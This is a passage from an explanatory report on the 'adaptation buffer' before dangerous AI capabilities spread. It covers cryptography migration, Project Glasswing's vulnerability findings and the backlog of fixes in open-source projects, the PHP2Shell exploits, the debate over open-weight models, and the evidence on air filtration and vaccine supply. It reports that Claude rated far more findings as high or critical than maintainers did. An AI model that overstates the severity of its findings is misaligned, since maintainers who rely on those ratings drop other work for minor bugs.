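| 2031 | Digital signatures in those systems |
| 2035 | All remaining US government systems |

The announcements have so far changed the plans of two rich companies that run modern software, and the government has not changed the dates set in the June order. Experts disagree about how quickly everyone else should act. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption but still advised migrating quickly. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up, but recommended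 a measured approach for most others. A rushed migration can itself cause failures, and an unpatched firewall is probably a more pressing danger for a small firm.

The new methods are also open to doubt. Just before the government's warning, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematical case for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company saw no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in both standards over the long run. SLH-DSA rests on different mathematics and can serve as a fallback for signatures. For keys, a system can combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Vought's memorandum allows such combinations as a stopgap but warns that they are complicated. It also requires agencies to make their systems *cryptographically agile*, which means an administrator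 can change the method through a setting instead of rebuilding the software. This would make the next replacement much quicker.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they made the discoveries "in recent months". If the four-to-seven-month lag measured for hacking also held for this kind of mathematics, which nobody has tested, an open model could help someone repeat the discoveries by about the middle of 2027. The two companies would be finishing their own migration around then, but the most important systems of US civilian agencies would have more than three years of migration left. The danger during those years depends on whether anyone can turn the weaknesses into a practical attack, and the companies have not published enough for outsiders to judge.

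## What happened when defenders had a head start of several months?

In 2026, the software industry had the closest thing yet to a direct test of the adaptation buffer. Selected defenders could use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing from 7 April. Attackers could download a comparable model, GLM-5.3, from late August, which gave the defenders a head start of just under five months. Some large companies used the time to fix a great deal of their own code. Volunteers who maintain open-source software fixed only a small share of the flaws the model found, and in October attackers targeted critical flaws in some of the most widely used software on the web.

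### What the partners found and fixed

Glasswing began with about 50 partners, chosen because many other organisations depend on their software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

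The ten thousand flaws have been found, but outsiders don't know how many the partners have fixed. Anthropic withheld the details because a list of unfixed flaws would help attackers. The indirect signs are encouraging. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put more than five times as many fixes as usual into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

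Mozilla is the clearest success. It made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April. Its tests with Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had contributed to Firefox 148. Firefox was still not safe, since GLM-5.3 later built working exploits from newer fixes, but Mozilla had fixed those 271 flaws before anyone could download a comparable model.

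Companies like Mozilla can move quickly because they pay engineers who know the code and they decide when to ship. Anthropic's business customers had the same advantage with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. They used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to these customers fixing their own code.

### The count for open-source software

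Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and only this part of the work has a public record. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The developers have fixed it.

Most of the other findings were still far from fixed. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first totals to an open-source security mailing list, which were 1,596 reports to 281 projects by 22 May and 97 known fixes. The table compares the May figures, most of them from The Decoder's *anthropic warns claude mythos preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, with those that Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard on 2 November.

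| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real |
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | Findings sent to a project's maintainers, including unreviewed ones |
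| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has answered |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Reported flaws with a released fix that Anthropic knows of |

By November, Anthropic had reported about 13% of its 37,966 candidates to maintainers. Maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not been told about, so the share of all candidates that had been fixed mostly reflects the backlog at Anthropic and its six review firms. Up to about 4,100 confirmed findings were still in that backlog, though some were duplicates. Of the findings that reached maintainers, 12% had a known fix, up from 6% in May.

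That share may be too low, because some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a notice and Anthropic has to search for those fixes. The share also doesn't account for the time users take to install the fixes.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: some fixes were invisible, maintainers were overloaded, and most reports were still inside the 90 days that maintainers normally get before the details become public. For the May reports, those 90 days had passed by late August. Even if all 629 fixes known in November belonged to the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known fix after more than five months (ignoring any that Anthropic later struck out as duplicates). The true share is probably higher, because some of the fixes must belong to later reports.

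### The critics

The security writer Bruce Schneier called the April launch successful publicity and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced some of the findings with older, cheaper models. Aisle had given those models the relevant code, which removed most of the search, and Schneier accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but very poor at turning them into attacks. Attackers could already find flaws with public models, so the head start was larger for building exploits.

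VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, published the harshest assessment. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with the 37,966 candidates and calls the result a "staggering failure". VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates and only 15 fixes since early September.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against the dashboard. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list that commits the company to each finding without revealing it. The dashboard counts 629. Garrity had noticed the mismatch himself in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger properly. His complaint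 about Anthropic's bookkeeping is fair, but by the dashboard's count maintainers fixed 208 more flaws between the two updates, rather than the 15 added to the ledger's count.

VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600 in those two months, as proof that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" as a ledger entry that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity's September analysis provides better evidence for the worry, because it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

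Two of VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real, but the firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Claude also overstates severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who trusts Claude's high and critical ratings will drop other work for a minor bug about two times in five.

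VulnCheck also argues that the flaws don't matter much to attackers. It traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws (CVEs) to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. This is weak evidence about the danger of the model, because one would hope for a low number when defenders find the flaws first and keep the details private until there is a fix. We can't infer from it what criminals would have done with the same model and a list of unfixed flaws.

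### Why the volunteers fell behind

An open-source maintainer has to confirm a flaw, fix it without breaking other people's software, and agree with everyone affected on when to publish. Anthropic says a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. A project with two volunteers and thirty such reports would have months of work to fit around the volunteers' other commitments. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

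The experience of curl, the data-transfer tool, shows that checking security reports can take maintainers hours. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos in the spring. After hours of checking, only one proved to be a vulnerability, and it was minor. VulnCheck says that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and rated six as low severity, with nine still open, although Cornelißen could not see the Stenberg post behind those numbers. Both curl and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped taking security reports for a time. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, which lets more people help with them but also lets attackers see them.

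Anthropic caused part of this load. By early October it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them. On 2 November the dashboard showed 3,225, because Anthropic had found that many were duplicates and had withdrawn some others. Maintainers seem to have received about 1,700 reports they didn't need.

Checking findings more carefully and reporting fewer of them might work better. Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that reproduces every finding before reporting it, and says that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. Cornelißen has an obvious interest in that comparison, and the service's 15 projects may have been more responsive than the other 680. Careful checking is also slow, and thousands of Anthropic's findings are waiting for it.

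Funding for open-source security has started to arrive. The PHP Foundation (2026), which supports the programming language PHP, says a grant announced in March helped it set up a security team in May. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security and let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, without giving them the model itself. Credits can pay for checking reports and drafting fixes, but they are less useful to a project that lacks people to review the drafts.

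Maintainers will also have to deal with a growing number of reports, because an open model helps defenders as well as attackers look for flaws. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a code-scanning service that Z.AI released alongside GLM-5.3. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) gives the company's own tally of 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some about 40 years old.

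### October 2026

Three weeks after Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, there was a run of disclosures so bad that people called the month "Black October".

PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, fared worst. On 21 October its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, that could let anyone run programs on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how long the fixes took.

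In 2024, a PHP developer saw the first signs of a flaw while fixing a problem from an outside audit. If a request hit its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody could find a way to exploit the flaw. Every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as forcing changes on many third-party extensions, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a "structural failure" of both decision-making and resources.

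The head start did not guarantee an early fix either. The Foundation helped to scan PHP with Mythos earlier in 2026, but it credits other researchers with showing how dangerous the old problem was. On 11 August the security firm Calif, working in an OpenAI programme for open-source software, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The fix then became the top priority and reached users 71 days later. GLM-5.3's weights had come out about two and a half weeks into that period.

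The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October, and the developers brought the release forward by a day. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that the Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the attack, and another security company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, so either the details had leaked earlier or somebody had found the flaws independently. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws a month later, one of them left over from an incomplete October repair.

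GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage source code, had similar problems that autumn. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were using a September flaw, which let strangers read files from a server, by the day after its disclosure. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an October flaw that received the maximum severity score and was present in 12 years of releases.

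Administrators who installed the GitLab update could still have been exposed. The Alpine Linux project, which makes an operating system popular on cloud servers, rebuilt its GitLab server after an attempted attack. It then found that upgrading GitLab had not fixed the underlying flaw in its copy of Ruby, the language GitLab uses, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

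### How much harm, and was it AI?

Silcock reports that Calif and Wiz, two security companies that found the PHP flaws, did so using GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed models. In the PHP Foundation's tests, researchers took over servers with default settings, and real attacks followed. Both are evidence against the sceptics who dismissed PHP2Shell as the kind of exploit that language models invent by assuming a server setup nobody would use.

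The evidence linking those attacks to open-weight models is circumstantial. GLM-5.3 had been available for about seven weeks when the first attempts came. Silcock says that people now use models to work back from any announced fix to an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. But a skilled team could have attacked PHP with a closed model or with no model at all, and the leaked video and early fixes would have helped any attacker.

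Recorded harm has been limited. GreyNoise, a company that uses decoy servers to detect attacks, lists 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses between 21 and 28 October in its log *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). Two attempts, both from the same address, succeeded on its vulnerable decoys. These figures don't give a success rate for the internet as a whole, most of which is not set up like a decoy, but GreyNoise saw a takeover only after a week of mass attempts. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, also reports "limited success" among criminals.

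The most serious known case involved better-organised attackers. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that China-linked hackers compromised 24 firewalls, hit targets in four countries and got into a network linked to the US government. Much of the disruption came from defensive measures, as many owners took servers offline until they could patch them. Silcock lists Wikimedia, DeviantArt, British government sites and Japanese banks among those affected.

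At the end of the month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. The attackers hijacked an AI tool, but it was Binance's own, and the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. The theft was part of a bad October, but it is poor evidence about open models.

### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

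A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month by then, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert expected existing trouble to accelerate, with more incidents, but he did not expect a new kind of disaster.

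*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 30 October 2026) revisited earlier warnings about the spread of AI cyber capabilities. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic had said that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Lambert now thought that prediction was more accurate, though the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

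Lambert still largely stood by the original claim, but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" described an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. Lambert remained confident partly because an attacker needs many things to succeed. For example, the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only on someone who visits the attacker's page.

Lambert infers what would have happened in April from what happened in September, but defenders had used Mythos for almost five months in between. An attacker with Mythos in April would have faced a Firefox that still had those 271 flaws, and partners' products with a large share of ten thousand more. September may have been quiet because of the head start, so the quiet doesn't show that the head start was unnecessary.

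On the other hand, most of the open-source flaws that Mythos found were still unfixed when GLM-5.3 arrived, and no catastrophe followed. This supports Lambert's view, since September should have been much worse if unfixed flaws and a capable open model were enough to cause a disaster. The stronger April warnings look overstated on this evidence, but two months is a short time, and attackers who have broken in somewhere valuable often stay quiet. Society as a whole would probably have survived an open Mythos in April, but with considerably more damage than occurred.

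Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, has forecast about 18 hard months. He falls between the two positions because he expects serious trouble but also expects it to end. The open-source figures suggest that 18 months is optimistic unless something changes. Between 22 May and 2 November, known fixes rose by 532, or about 100 a month, while reports rose by almost 3,500. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already had in November. Many of those reports are minor or mistaken, so the dangerous ones could be fixed much sooner, but only if maintainers can identify them.

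### What one case can show

We can't tell how many attacks Glasswing's head start prevented, because there is no 2026 without Glasswing to compare against. OpenAI and Google were improving their own models during the same months, developers were fixing flaws anyway, and Anthropic chose both the partners and most of the numbers it published. The case also concerns software, where someone can write a fix in days, whereas five months would have helped a vaccine plant very little.

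The partners and the volunteer maintainers got findings from the same model over the same period. The partners, who had paid engineers and controlled their own releases, appear to have fixed far more, but their figures are private, so the size of the difference can't be checked. At the summer's pace, three more months of restriction would have added about 300 known open-source fixes. If maintainers had been able to handle twice as many findings from the start, they might have added more fixes than that without any extra restriction.

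PHP's experience supports this reading. Its security team had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but couldn't agree on a fix. Once the team had a working exploit and several people the Foundation could pay to work on nothing else, it shipped a fix in ten weeks.

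## How long does it take to clean the air in buildings?

Installing ventilation across many buildings takes decades at the usual pace of renovation because workers have to do it one building at a time, whereas any server owner could download the PHP fix once its developers had released it. Portable filters and ultraviolet lamps can start cleaning a room within days, but trials have not yet shown how many infections they prevent.

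### How much clean air a room gets

A person with a respiratory infection breathes out particles that can carry the virus. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) explains that short-range spread happens within about two metres, while smaller particles can float for hours and infect someone across the room. Wind disperses these particles outdoors, but indoors they build up until something removes them.

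Ventilation replaces room air with outdoor air. Filtration pushes room air through a material that traps the particles, and a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter catches nearly all of them. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages airborne microbes so that they can no longer infect anyone, though the particles stay in the air. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers enclose them or aim them above head height. *Far-UVC* lamps use a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, and can shine on an occupied room if the dose stays within exposure limits.

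Engineers compare all three in *equivalent air changes per hour*. A device provides one air change an hour if, each hour, it supplies as much clean air as the room holds. Because clean air mixes with the old air, one change removes only about 63% of the contaminants, as TIME explains, and the next removes 63% of what remains. With *n* air changes an hour, the share left after *t* hours is

*e*^(−*nt*)

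If an infected person stays in the room, the concentration settles at a level proportional to 1/*n*. Going from two air changes to four cuts it in half, while going from ten to twelve cuts it by only a sixth.

In a school trial, *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025) studied 200 American classrooms with a median volume of 247 cubic metres and 3.3 air changes an hour. Four purifiers delivering 180 cubic metres an hour each would add 2.9 air changes an hour, which in theory cuts the concentration by 47%. US health authorities recommend at least five air changes an hour in workplaces, and American operating theatres need 20, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*. Far-UVC achieved the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour against airborne bacteria in a room-sized test chamber, though the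 figure for ultraviolet light depends on the microbe because some are easier to damage.

### From a standard to a building

Until recently, American building codes did not address infection risk. According to slides from the Environmental Law Institute, the White House asked ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, for a national standard on a very tight schedule. ASHRAE's board approved the project on 6 December 2022, and ASHRAE (2023) announced the result, Standard 241, seven months later in July, which is very fast for an engineering standard.

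Standard 241 covers new buildings, existing ones and major renovations. It includes an "infection risk management mode" for periods of elevated risk, so a building can keep extra air-cleaning capacity in reserve without paying to run it all year. Owners don't have to follow the standard until a government adopts it. Facilities Dive notes that American municipalities commonly write ASHRAE's standards into their building codes.

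Adoption usually has several steps. The International Code Council publishes model codes, which are templates for local law, every three years. A state or city then adopts an edition, often years later and with changes. Builders then have to comply when they construct or substantially renovate a building, but the owner of an untouched building usually has to do nothing. ASHRAE's *2026-27 Public Policy Priorities*, issued three years after Standard 241, still urges the writers of model codes to take the first step by referring to the standard.

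Belgium tried a more direct route. In November 2022, it passed a law on the air in enclosed places open to the public, including existing buildings. SPF Santé publique (2022), the health ministry, said that operators would need an air-quality meter, a risk analysis and an action plan from December 2023, and would have to apply for certification from January 2025. Neither date held, because a second law, passed in May 2024, moved the start to 1 January 2027, as Mensura's *Update on the indoor air quality legislation* explains.

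Even that date applies only to the first group of places. *From Law to Public Health Impact* (Timmerman, 2026), a presentation for the ministry, gives the end of 2037 as the deadline for all of them to have the meter, analysis and plan. Certification will not become compulsory until 2038 at the earliest, 13 years later than first planned, and the government had not yet published the decree setting out how it will work. Belgium has 40 inspectors to enforce the law. According to an online *FAQ*, the law does not cover homes or workplaces reserved for staff, though separate rules cover workplaces.

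The law also requires operators to plan improvements towards reference levels for clean air, but not to meet them. The stricter level is 40 cubic metres of outdoor air per person per hour. With 20 people in one of Sun and colleagues' classrooms, that is 3.2 air changes an hour, about what those classrooms already had.

### How fast buildings turn over

If a rule takes effect only when somebody builds or renovates, the renovation rate sets the pace. Let *r* be the share of buildings that owners upgrade each year. After *t* years, the upgraded share is

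1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

If 4% of the remaining buildings are upgraded each year, it takes about 17 years to upgrade half of all buildings. In five months, roughly the head start that Project Glasswing gave software defenders, only 1.7% would be upgraded.

Data on American public schools suggest that 4% is optimistic. According to FacilitiesNet, fewer than a third have had improvements since 2010, which works out at about 3% a year over 13 or 14 years. Fewer than half have ever had a meaningful renovation or replacement, although the average main building is 49 years old, which implies a rate of roughly 1.4% a year for thorough work. Ventilation equipment wears out sooner than walls, so the table also shows what would happen if owners replaced 5% of systems a year, as they might if each lasted 20 years.

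| Share upgraded each year | Basis | After five months | After five years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Assumed 20-year equipment life | 2.1% | 23% | 14 years |
| 4% | Illustration | 1.7% | 18% | 17 years |
| 3% | US schools, any improvement since 2010 | 1.3% | 14% | 23 years |
| 1.4% | US schools, meaningful renovation | 0.6% | 7% | 49 years |

Even these rates overstate the progress, because a school that got a new roof may count as improved without having cleaner air. The count also starts only when the rule takes effect. If the 2027 model code included Standard 241 and a state adopted that edition in 2029, half the state's buildings would comply by about 2046 at the 4% rate.

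The earlier example of refitting buildings allowed 36 months. To reach even half the stock in that time, owners would have to upgrade about 21% of buildings a year, five times the illustrative rate. Ordinary renovation never reaches that rate, so it would take a dedicated programme with its own funding. American schools received such funding.

### What emergency money did for American schools

The US Government Accountability Office surveyed school districts in autumn 2019 for its report *K-12 Education* (2020). It estimated that 41% of districts already needed to update or replace heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems in at least half their schools, or about 36,000 schools nationwide. One school still had a boiler from the 1930s.

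Between March 2020 and March 2021, Congress provided nearly $190 billion in pandemic relief for schools. Districts could spend it on almost anything pandemic-related and had until September 2024 to commit the last of it. According to GAO's *School Districts Reported Spending Initial COVID Relief Funds on Meeting Students' Needs* (2024), 46.2% of districts reported spending some of the money on ventilation in the 2021–22 school year. More districts reported spending it on cleaning and on keeping people six feet apart, when health authorities had only just accepted that the virus was airborne. Of the 17 districts that GAO interviewed, 13 had upgraded their systems or done something else to improve the air.

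These figures count every district that spent anything, so one that bought a few filters counts the same as one that replaced every system. Surveys suggest that cheap measures were more common. In *Disparities in Implementing COVID-19 Prevention Strategies in Public Schools*, 74.6% of schools had inspected their existing systems in 2021–22 and 66.8% opened windows when it was safe, but only 27.3% used HEPA filtration in classrooms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found in 2022 that most public schools had made no major investment in ventilation, according to KFF Health News' *Covid Funding Pries Open a Door to Improving Air Quality in Schools*. In another CDC survey late that year, described in *Ventilation Improvements Among K–12 Public School Districts* (Mark-Carew, Kang and colleagues, 2023), the most common measure was keeping air flowing through the building during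 school hours, which 50.7% of districts reported.

The total amount of money doesn't seem to have been the main limit. CMM's *Schools Prioritizing Federal Funds to Improve Air Quality* describes the spending plans of 5,004 districts, which set aside $5.5 billion for filtration and air systems, an average of about $260,000 per school. At that price, work on all 36,000 schools in GAO's estimate would have cost $9.4 billion, or 5% of the relief money. This total is too low because a complete replacement can cost far more than $260,000, but the relief money could have covered a much higher one.

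Old buildings and scarce labour were harder to overcome. In a survey of 88 districts in late 2021, ASHRAE's *Managing Air Quality During the Pandemic* found that the biggest obstacle was existing systems that could not meet expert recommendations. Districts interviewed for Building Design + Construction's *School districts are prioritizing federal funds for air filtration, HVAC upgrades* also blamed supply chains and inflation, and the study the article draws on also lists a shortage of staff to run the projects. A government that wants to refit schools quickly in the next emergency would do well to survey the buildings and design the work beforehand.

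### Filters and lamps that need no building work

Portable devices avoid most of these obstacles. Staff can plug in a filter within minutes of delivery. A school can build a homemade version, the Corsi-Rosenthal box, in an afternoon by taping a household fan to several furnace filters. Far-UVC lamps can stand in a corner, though for a permanent installation someone has to work out where the light will fall.

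| Option | Time to install | Price | What limits supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building ventilation | Months to years | About $260,000 per school in relief plans | Contractors, equipment, old systems |
| Portable HEPA filter | Minutes after delivery | About £240 ($323) each | Factory output |
| Home-made filter box | An hour or so | Usually the cheapest filter in the US | Stocks of fans and furnace filters |
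| Far-UVC lamp | Minutes on a stand, longer on a ceiling | $500 to $2,500 each | Few makers, costly gas-filled lamps |

Hay and colleagues put the running costs of each device at £27 a year for electricity and £62 for a replacement filter. At 15 devices per care home, five years would cost £10,275 per home and about £154 million for all care homes in England.

Whether lamps or filters give more clean air for the money is disputed. The researcher Damon Binder argues that filters are cheaper at current prices. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, replies that Binder priced a $2,500 lamp when a $500 one exists, that filters are noisy, and that lamps do much better in large rooms. By jefftk's modelling, the $500 lamp provides 11.6 equivalent air changes an hour in a 30-square-metre room, or about 870 cubic metres of clean air. Matching that would take five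 or six of Hay and colleagues' communal-room filters on the quiet setting they used, or fewer on a louder one. The lamp's output also falls to about 70% of its initial level over 11,000 hours.

Supply would be a problem for all of these in an emergency. The United States has nearly 100,000 public schools. If each had 25 classrooms and each classroom needed four purifiers, as in Sun and colleagues' trial, schools alone would need about ten million. Home-made boxes would help in the US, where furnace filters and fans are already mass-market goods, but less in countries where people don't heat their homes with furnaces. Production of far-UVC lamps is nowhere near this scale. LED versions could eventually be much cheaper, but the technology is still immature.

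Regulation can also hold back a device that is quick to install. In *Class-ACT*, Noakes, Burridge and colleagues (2025) planned to test filters and ultraviolet light in 30 English primary schools, but dropped the ultraviolet part because there was no adequate guidance on using it in schools. Belgium's rules for air purifiers allow ultraviolet light only between 240 and 280 nanometres, so far-UVC, at 222 nanometres, would need an exemption backed by proof that it is safe and works.

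### Do they prevent infections?

Filters cut particle levels by 48% in the classrooms Noakes and colleagues studied, and portable purifiers cut them by 29% in a Norwegian pilot by Julin, Elgersma and colleagues (*Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control*, 2026). Showing that fewer people get ill has been much harder.

In the most substantial trial, Hay and colleagues randomly assigned 91 English care homes to use HEPA filters in bedrooms and communal rooms or to carry on as usual, and followed 1,158 residents for one winter each. Residents with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, and those without averaged 1.04. After adjustment, the ratio of the two rates was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). Hay and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to justify care homes buying filters. A smaller Australian trial, *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory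 Infections in Residential Aged Care*, found infections in 25% of residents with a filter and 34% of those without, but it had only 135 residents, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The English homes received rather little clean air. The bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting and delivered 60 cubic metres an hour, or 1.6 air changes an hour in a room of 15 square metres with a 2.5-metre ceiling. In a communal room five times that size, one of the larger filters would add less than one air change an hour. Hay and colleagues considered stronger filtration but thought residents would not accept the noise and the cold draught.

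The trial was also designed to detect a halving of infections, which is a lot to expect. Suppose half of all infections come through the air of the treated rooms and the rest from close contact, surfaces or elsewhere. If filters halved the concentration of virus in those rooms, infections would fall by about a quarter. Hay and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with a reduction of that size.

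Results for ultraviolet light are similar. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, switched conventional germicidal devices on and off in the communal areas of four Australian care homes over 110 weeks. The main analysis gave a ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.09. A second analysis, of the long-term trend, found a statistically significant 12.2% reduction in weekly infections, but the researchers added it after the pandemic had lengthened the trial.

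Far-UVC has the largest reported effects, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, reported 88% fewer hospital-treated infections in a Danish care home with lamps in its common rooms. In a second home, with lamps in the bedrooms too, the reduction was only 31% and could have been chance. Adding lamps should not reduce protection, so something other than the lamps probably explains part of the difference. The homes were not randomly assigned, there was only one home of each kind, and one of the researchers works for the lamp's manufacturer.

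Evidence from schools is mixed. Sun and colleagues gave some classrooms real purifiers and others identical-looking ones without filters. The odds of high virus levels were half as great with the real purifiers, but the interval for that ratio ran from 0.08 to 3.25, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The real purifiers did reduce the number of different viruses in the air by about one per classroom. *Air cleaners and respiratory infections in schools* reported 13 absences for respiratory infections with filters and 22 without in two Swiss classes, too few to be sure of an effect. Julin and colleagues cite an Italian trial in which absence fell by 12.5%, a borderline result. The largest effect comes from the oldest data. *Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students* reported that after a preschool installed ultraviolet lamps in December 1945, absence for respiratory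 illness fell to between a third and a half of its earlier level in most months, but this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment.

Most of these estimates suggest a benefit, which was around 8% or 9% in the better-designed care-home trials, with a wide margin of error. That would be modest for one care home, but it could matter more in an epidemic because the effect compounds. If every infected person passed the disease to 9% fewer people, the tenth round of infections would be about 60% smaller. But devices in care homes alone would not achieve that, since people also catch diseases at home, at work and on buses.

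Advocates of mass deployment expect far more. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* estimates that ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light together could cut the spread of a measles-like pathogen by 68%, though no trial has come close to confirming this. A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune, so even a 68% cut would leave about five infections, and the outbreak would keep growing. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* cites a cost of $120 billion to $420 billion to improve the air in US public buildings.

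Randomised trials of stronger systems would be cheap by comparison. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out a randomised trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes, and *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned ultraviolet trial in French ones. Somebody should also test filters at full power, because residents who would switch off a loud, draughty machine in an ordinary winter might keep it on during a lethal pandemic.

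## How quickly can vaccines, drugs and masks be supplied?

An air filter works against any airborne virus, but a vaccine has to match a particular pathogen, so nobody can finish making one until that pathogen appears. Vaccine supply therefore has two stages. Preparation takes years of studying virus families, building plants and training staff. Response takes weeks or months, from when somebody recognises an outbreak until enough people are protected.

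Early warning about an AI model helps only with preparation. If a frontier model could help someone build a virus, a government can use the months before an open model matches it to reserve a factory or buy masks. But the government can't start designing a vaccine, because it doesn't know which virus the vaccine will have to stop.

### From genome to vaccination, 2020 to 2021

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccine development. Design was quick because research on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target and how to keep it in the right shape. AI may improve vaccine designs, but it can save little time at this step.

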